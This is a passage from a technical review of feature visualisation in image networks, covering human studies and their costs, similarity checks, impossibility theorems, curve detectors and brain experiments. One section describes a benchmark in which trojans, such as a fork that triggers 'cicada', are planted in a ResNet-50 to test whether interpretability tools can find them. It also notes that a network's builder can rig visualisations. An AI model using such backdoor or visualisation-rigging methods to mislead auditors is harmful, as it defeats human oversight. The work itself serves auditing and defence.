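$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, p / p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,(p - p_\mu)/(1 - p_\mu) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a point with average activation therefore scores 0.5. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.85.

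Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance for every feature, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 in this example. Random clicks score lower still when a feature is active in only a small area. One of their main findings is that people do better on networks whose features are active in small areas. The bias doesn't undermine this finding, because it would lower scores on those networks. The rank correlation behind the finding was 0.91, though across only six networks.

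People may also score above chance on the click task by clicking on the main object in every photograph, if features tend to be active on objects. Running the task with uninformative references, as in the control experiment, would show how much this strategy helps.

The final analysis covers 377 participants and about 13,400 responses. The median click score was 86 out of 100 for an ordinary vision transformer trained on labelled images and 71 to 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. Descriptions of the newer models' features were also less accurate, and participants agreed with each other less.

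These results don't isolate the effect of synthetic images, because every participant saw a MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps. Leaving out the MACO image for half the participants would have taken little extra work and shown whether it helped, hindered or made no difference.

### None of these studies varied the settings

The experiments compared whole pipelines, each combining a network, an objective, an image representation and a set of optimisation settings. None compared different learning rates, step counts or momentum coefficients. When participants do badly with a pipeline's images, its settings may be the cause, but the results can't show which settings or how to change them. Borowski and colleagues note that tuning the settings to each layer might improve people's performance.

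This also limits what the advantage of photographs shows about feature visualisation in general. Better settings would have to close a gap of 10 to 19 points on the task with two new photographs. That seems difficult on GoogLeNet, where people had already tuned the method, but it may be more realistic on networks where the usual settings work badly.

#### What would such a study cost?

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit for 30 responses. Participants were paid $2.79 for 40 trials, which accounts for about $15,000 of the total. The rest presumably covers platform fees and people who fail the quality checks.

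A study of optimisation settings wouldn't need to test every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 per network, a number they chose using a pilot and a power calculation. They wanted to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between networks, which they judged large enough to matter in practice. Results for two learning rates could easily differ by less, so a study comparing them might need a larger sample.

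If a study tests two settings on the same $n$ units, with $r$ responses per unit for each setting, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2a(1-a)}{r} + \tau^2\right)}$$

where $a$ is the typical accuracy and $\tau$ is how much the true effect of changing the setting varies between units. Suppose that accuracy is about 70% and the effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 84 units and 30 responses each, the standard error is 1.7 points. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.7 points at the usual 5% significance level.

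The table applies these assumptions and the $3.60 figure to some possible designs:

| Design, with 30 responses per unit and setting | Approximate cost | Difference it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 settings, 84 units | $600 | 4.7 points |
| 2 settings, 470 units | $3,400 | 2 points |
| 16 settings, 84 units | $4,800 | 7.4 points between any two, after correcting for 120 comparisons |
| 16 settings, all 7,000 units | $400,000 | Less than 1 point |

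Comparing two settings would therefore cost far less than the headline figure of $25,000. Testing a whole grid of settings requires more comparisons, which raises the cost and reduces sensitivity. A better approach would be to narrow the grid with a machine judge, then test the best two or three settings with people on new units.

Testing more units with fewer responses each would also help. Collecting 3 responses per setting for each of 840 units, instead of 30 for each of 84, would reduce the detectable difference from 4.7 to 3.7 points with the same total number of responses. This would require ten times as many visualisations, which is practical if each image takes a minute but not if each unit needs a search lasting hours.

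Colin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a pilot with 80 neurons. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from their data and found that using only 60 neurons changed the average score by about 0.006. This probably overstates how reliable 60 neurons are, because each sample of 60 contains three quarters of the original set. The variation between neurons, inferred from their smaller samples, suggests an error of about 0.013 for 60 new neurons, which is another reason to test more. For their main study, which covered nearly 6,000 features, they paid about 440 people $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 before any platform fees.

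The task's difficulty also affects how well a study can tell settings apart. When nearly everyone succeeds, as with VITAL's class outputs, good settings will look the same as excellent ones, and when people are close to guessing, as with photographs from the 99th percentile, good settings may look the same as bad ones. A pilot could find a level at which people are right about 70 or 75% of the time. Each participant should also see a given unit with only one setting, because what they learn from the first set of images would help them with the second.

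## Can the images be checked against the network itself?

A low score in a human study may be due to the picture, the task or the participant. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by running a visualisation back through the network and comparing the resulting activity with the activity that photographs cause. They can also test visualisations on units whose behaviour they already partly know.

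### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

A photograph of a cat activates units in every layer before it activates the "cat" output. If a visualisation of that output explains how the network recognises cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues based a check on this idea. They applied it to output units of GoogLeNet because the class labels supply matching photographs for each output, and they left out photographs that the network misclassified.

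To compare two images at one layer, they rank all the layer's activations for each image and correlate the two sets of ranks. This measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the activations come in the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They compute three averages for every layer:

- $s_{\text{same}}$, the similarity between photographs of the same class, which is the upper baseline.
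- $s_{\text{diff}}$, the similarity between photographs of different classes, which is the lower baseline.
- $s_{\text{vis}}$, the similarity between a class's visualisations and its photographs.

The score for the layer is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the average similarity is 0.40 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.25 between visualisations and photographs of their own class, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the visualisations are no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of other classes are.

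A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten random classes, ten visualisations of each, and a fraction of the possible pairs. The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low scores extend into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, beyond the low-level features that could acceptably differ in a synthetic image. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

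That seems too strong for a result from one network and one visualisation method. The score could also be low partly because the measure compares activations position by position. An image covered in eyes will differ from a photograph with two eyes even if the same channel responds to both. The upper baseline allows for some differences in layout, but photographs rarely repeat one motif everywhere. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing them would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

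The score is also unstable where the two baselines are close. If the gap between them is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the raw similarity moves the score by half its range. The researchers dropped layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. They got the same overall result with two other similarity measures, so the low scores probably don't depend on using ranks.

Visualisations might also fail because they are unusual images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines using two sets of photographs that differ from the network's training data, one containing only unfamiliar kinds of object. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled ordinary photographs. An unfamiliar subject is therefore not enough to explain the result. But both sets still have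 the lighting, layout and detail of photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger departure from photographs could explain it.

#### Could the check choose settings?

A researcher could visualise a few output units at every candidate setting and keep the setting with the highest score in the middle layers. This would need no participants and no second network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the check to anyone proposing a new method, but they ran it on only one existing method, so we can't tell from their result whether other settings would have passed.

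If this check were the only criterion, though, it would favour the wrong images. A copied photograph of the right class would score about 1. Cat photographs also contain sofas and lawns, which activate other units, so an image that isolated the cat might score lower for leaving them out. VITAL would have an advantage because it is designed to match the activations of photographs at several layers.

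Hidden units have no class labels, so a researcher would have to use each unit's dataset examples. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its examples won't resemble each other much, which lowers the upper baseline. A visualisation showing only cats could then score well despite missing the cars.

An image could also pass the check without isolating what makes a unit respond. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to grass, while its visualisation shows realistic cows on grass. This image would pass because it activates the same earlier units as the photographs, even though the cows don't affect the unit's response.

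The check measures which units are active, whether or not they influence the target. Two images could activate thousands of the same units that have almost no effect on the "cat" output. Weighting each activation by its effect on the target would bring the measure closer to its purpose, but the score would then depend on how the researcher estimates that effect.

### What do the impossibility theorems prove?

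Geirhos and colleagues also asked when an image that maximises activation is guaranteed to be informative. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect optimiser that gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The user may then use any method to predict the unit's activation on new images.

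Predicting the value halfway between the minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorems show that, for most kinds of function, no method is guaranteed to do better. The user can't even be sure of telling whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A single-pixel image shows why. Suppose one unit outputs 0 from black to mid-grey, then rises steadily to 1 at white. Another rises steadily from 0 at black to 1 at mid-grey, then stays at 1. Both units have a minimum of 0 at black and a maximum of 1 at white, but at mid-grey the first outputs 0 and the second 1. A prediction for mid-grey based only on these extremes would be the same for both units, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them. Several shades tie for the first unit's minimum and the second's maximum, but tilting the flat parts slightly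 would remove the ties and barely change the result.

Knowing more about the function helps only in restricted cases:

| What the user knows about the function | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It consists of linear pieces, or it never falls when the inputs rise | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
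| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
| It has a known maximum steepness | Nothing better than the halfway guess if that maximum is at least twice the average slope between the extremes |
| It is linear, with several inputs | An exact answer in some cases, but not in general |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | An exact answer for every input |

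An image that maximises a unit's output and one that minimises it may not be enough to identify the unit's function, even if that function is linear and depends on only two pixels. One unit might output the brightness of the first pixel, and another might output 1 minus the brightness of the second. Both units reach their maximum when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum when the colours are swapped. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

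A regulariser can remove this ambiguity. For the linear unit at the start of this report, the best image under a squared-length penalty was $w/(2\lambda)$, so anyone who knows $\lambda$ can recover the unit's weights from the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make visualisations of linear functions more reliable. Unusually, the regulariser here adds information about the unit as well as making the image easier to read.

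#### How far does this apply to trained networks?

The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every function of a given kind and every possible image, including pure static. They don't show that predictions will usually fail for a network trained on photographs. One version does cover trained networks, but its proof uses training data that, unlike real training data, are chosen to suit the function and consist of uniformly random images.

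Geirhos and colleagues defend their result by saying that their counterexamples are simple functions, which ordinary training could plausibly produce. They do not establish how often this happens.

People's above-chance performance with synthetic images doesn't contradict the theorems, because a person's way of reading an image may happen to suit the units in the study. Geirhos and colleagues argue that it would then fail for other units with the same visualisations, but this will rarely matter if training rarely produces those units. People did better than chance across hundreds of units, which suggests that trained units are easier to interpret from their visualisations than the theorems' worst case, at least when the photographs come from the extremes. With less extreme photographs, people performed near chance, which is closer to that worst case.

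The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, but the evidence is mixed. The earlier finding about units with steadier gradients supports this, but how far the whole optimisation path was from a straight line had almost no relation to interpretability (rank correlation 0.02).

None of this favours dataset examples, because Geirhos and colleagues say that the theorems extend to lists of top photographs. But an auditor who receives a network from someone else shouldn't rely on feature visualisations alone, because the network's builder can rig them.

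### Can people find a feature that researchers planted?

Researchers can create part of a ground truth by training a network to associate a chosen feature with an unrelated class. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 such associations, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. One of them makes the network more likely to answer "cicada" when a photograph contains a fork. Participants saw ten synthetic images made for the "cicada" output and tried to pick the planted feature from eight options.

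Four of the planted features were small pictures, such as a smiley, pasted into a photograph. Another four were styles, such as elephant skin, applied to the whole image, and the rest were everyday objects. The network gave the planted answer for 92 to 98% of test images with a pasted picture and 82 to 100% of those with a style, but only 31 to 43% of those with an object.

For each method, the researchers made 100 visualisations per planted feature and kept the ten that best met the method's objective, so nobody selected them by eye. A separate group of 100 people judged each method's images. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

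| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, Fourier representation | Maximises the output unit, or hidden neurons that strongly affect it | No convincing success |
| Feature visualisation of the output, CPPN representation | Uses a small network to draw the image, and optimises that network | Among the best on average |
| Feature visualisation of hidden neurons, CPPN representation | Maximises ten neurons that strongly affect the output | Less effective than visualising the output |
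| TABOR | Tries to reconstruct the planted feature under several penalties | No convincing success |
| Adversarial patches | Optimises a small picture that changes the answer when pasted into photographs | Not among the best on average |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Makes such patches with an image generator | Among the best on average |
| SNAFUE | Finds natural images that the network represents much like the synthetic patches | Among the best on average |
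| All nine sets of images together | Shows participants every method's images | Best overall, but not by a significant margin |

With the best single method, people got the right answer 49% of the time. No method worked well for styles. The authors summarise the results slightly differently in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which launched a contest based on the benchmark. It lists adversarial patches among the relatively successful methods and doesn't mention the CPPN version of feature visualisation.

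The comparison between the Fourier and CPPN versions is the most useful one for choosing settings. Both maximised the same output units of the same network, using the same software library, but the CPPN version was among the best methods and the Fourier version among the worst. Because participants' answers could be right or wrong, this is better evidence that the image representation matters than a preference for one set of pictures would be. Other learning rates or step counts might have suited the Fourier version better, so the result doesn't show that the Fourier representation is always worse.

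Casper and colleagues also tried CLIP as an automatic judge. It did worse than people and was less consistent, so using CLIP to tune settings on planted features could favour the wrong images.

#### The competition with secret features

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the 12 known features, set by a method that retrains an image generator. Entrants also tried to identify four secret features (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without a list of options, which is closer to investigating an unfamiliar network.

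Two of the five entries, the record-setting generator and TextCAVs, identified all four planted features. TextCAVs makes no images and ranks written concepts by how sensitive the network is to each. Both entries compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which helps to separate planted features from ordinary ones. Nobody has an equivalent comparison network for an ordinary unit whose behaviour developed during training.

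Prototype Generation, the entry closest to standard feature visualisation, found three of the four planted features and guessed "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. It optimises pixels directly and uses only weak regularisers. This is meant to make the images' paths through the network more natural, but the competition didn't measure whether it does. The method also needed a different objective, because maximising the class score tended to obscure planted features with the class's stronger, ordinary ones.

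#### Why success may not carry over

A benchmark of planted features measures whether a method reveals one known part of what a unit responds to, but doesn't measure whether the rest of the picture is accurate. A faithful picture of the "cicada" output should presumably show cicadas, because the network still recognises them, but only the fork counts towards the benchmark score. In one competition entry, the guess for a feature planted in the "punching bag" class was "boxing gloves". This was wrong, but the network may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags.

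Settings that do well on planted features may also do badly on ordinary units. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create a strong association, which may be much easier to find than a real fault. They also chose features that the general public would recognise easily, whereas a hidden unit may respond weakly to several things with no common name. In that case, no list of eight options would include the right answer.

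Even so, planted features let a researcher tune settings on some known answers and test them on others. With only 12 features of three types, the result could depend heavily on which ones are in the test set.

### What did the work on curve detectors establish?

The most thorough comparison between visualisations and other evidence is in *Curve Detectors*, where Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that ten units in an early layer of GoogLeNet detect curves, each at a different orientation. The units' visualisations always showed curves, even with a diversity term in the objective.

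The researchers then looked at how one unit responds across its whole range of activation. Photographs that activated it strongly contained curves like the one in its visualisation, and those that activated it weakly had flatter or slightly rotated curves. Curves rotated by more than 45 degrees pushed the unit furthest below the level at which it becomes active. A list of top dataset examples would have shown only the first of these results.

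The top photographs could also have misled them, because many showed clocks. To find out what caused the unit's response, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into the unit. The largest contributions came from curves in the photographs.

One of the researchers labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The labels matched strong activations well, but the unit is active on only 11% of inputs, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. They attribute the rest to noise and to subtle curves that the labeller missed. They did find such curves in many of the images, but this explanation lets them discount labels that contradict the hypothesis. A second labeller would have made the explanation more convincing.

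The researchers also drew their own curves, which let them vary orientation and curvature separately. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and these were similar to the visualisation in orientation and curvature. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated the units less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the angles.

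These drawings provide information that no single optimal image can. Cadena and colleagues point out that the image with the strongest response gives a very incomplete picture of a unit, because it doesn't show which changes the unit ignores. For example, a researcher can't tell from one red curve whether the colour affects the unit's response.

Later work examined the network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) works out the curve-detecting algorithm from them and implements it in artificial units built from scratch. These units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals. This is much stronger evidence than a picture, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced units that behaved differently. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also uses drawn stimuli and an analysis of the weights to study units that seem to respond where fine detail meets a smoother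 area.

The curve detectors could help test optimisation settings, because a researcher can use drawings to find each unit's preferred orientation without any visualisation. The researcher could then measure the angle of the curve in each visualisation and compare it with that orientation. Settings that gave the wrong angle would fail a test that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

#### Why curves are an easy case

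Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because the units are only a few layers from the input and curves are easy to draw, unlike dog fur, which can't be drawn as a function of two numbers. The project took months instead of the week they had expected. They say they understood the basics at first glance from visualisations and dataset examples. This is encouraging, but they could confirm it only because the later tests were possible.

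The approach was already less clear one layer later. A unit there seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers had chosen the drawn curves to suit the wrong hypothesis, so tests with those curves alone would have given an incomplete account of the unit.

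Even the simple units' visualisations contain small, unexplained lines at right angles to the curve, and these appear in images from many different networks. The researchers suggest that wheel spokes, clock markings, fur or a shortcut in the network's algorithm could explain the lines, but none of these explanations is clearly the best. The lines are unlikely to be an accident of one network because they recur across many, but all the images came from similar optimisation methods, which could have produced them.

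### What do tests on brains add?

Brain researchers can test a synthetic image by showing it to an animal or a person and measuring the response. Bashivan and colleagues did this in 2019 with macaque monkeys, using images optimised to excite a visual area called V4. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tested people with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

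Nobody can calculate gradients through a real brain, so they first needed a model of one. They ran film clips through Inception V3, an image classifier, and collected about 78,000 activation values per frame. They fitted a linear model to predict people's fMRI responses to the same clips from these values. To make an image for a brain region, they maximised the predicted response with 2,500 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, subtracting what the target region had in common with the others.

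Researchers made images for five brain regions and showed them to two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and one in the other. In another experiment, they made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four other people. The difference was significant in three regions, including one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies.

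These experiments test the model of the brain, because the optimiser uses only the predicted response and the real response could be much weaker. If the predicted response to an image were high because of a quirk of Inception V3, there would be little reason to expect a person's visual cortex to respond to it. The measured responses are therefore new evidence that the model has captured something about those regions.

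In an artificial network, the optimiser reads the unit's real activation at every step, so showing the finished image to the network again would only return a number the researcher already has. A strong response to the image still leaves open what the image reveals about the unit's behaviour on other inputs.

A successful brain experiment leaves much of that question open too. If an image containing eyes, skin and hair excites a face region, the measurement doesn't show which of these mattered. Shinkle and Lescroart describe their interpretation of the images' content as qualitative. They also chose some settings for how the images looked. For images optimised for single points in the brain, they changed the starting image and decorrelated the colours to make the results easier to interpret, but they don't know how these changes affect real brain responses.

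Their images did suggest a new hypothesis. One patch of cortex outside the established regions produced images resembling upright bodies, and they say the hypothesis needs experimental validation. An obvious test would be to show people ordinary photographs of bodies and other objects, and compare that patch's responses. The same kind of test is much easier in an artificial network. For the curve detectors, a researcher could draw one curve with the small perpendicular lines and one without, and read off both activations in seconds.
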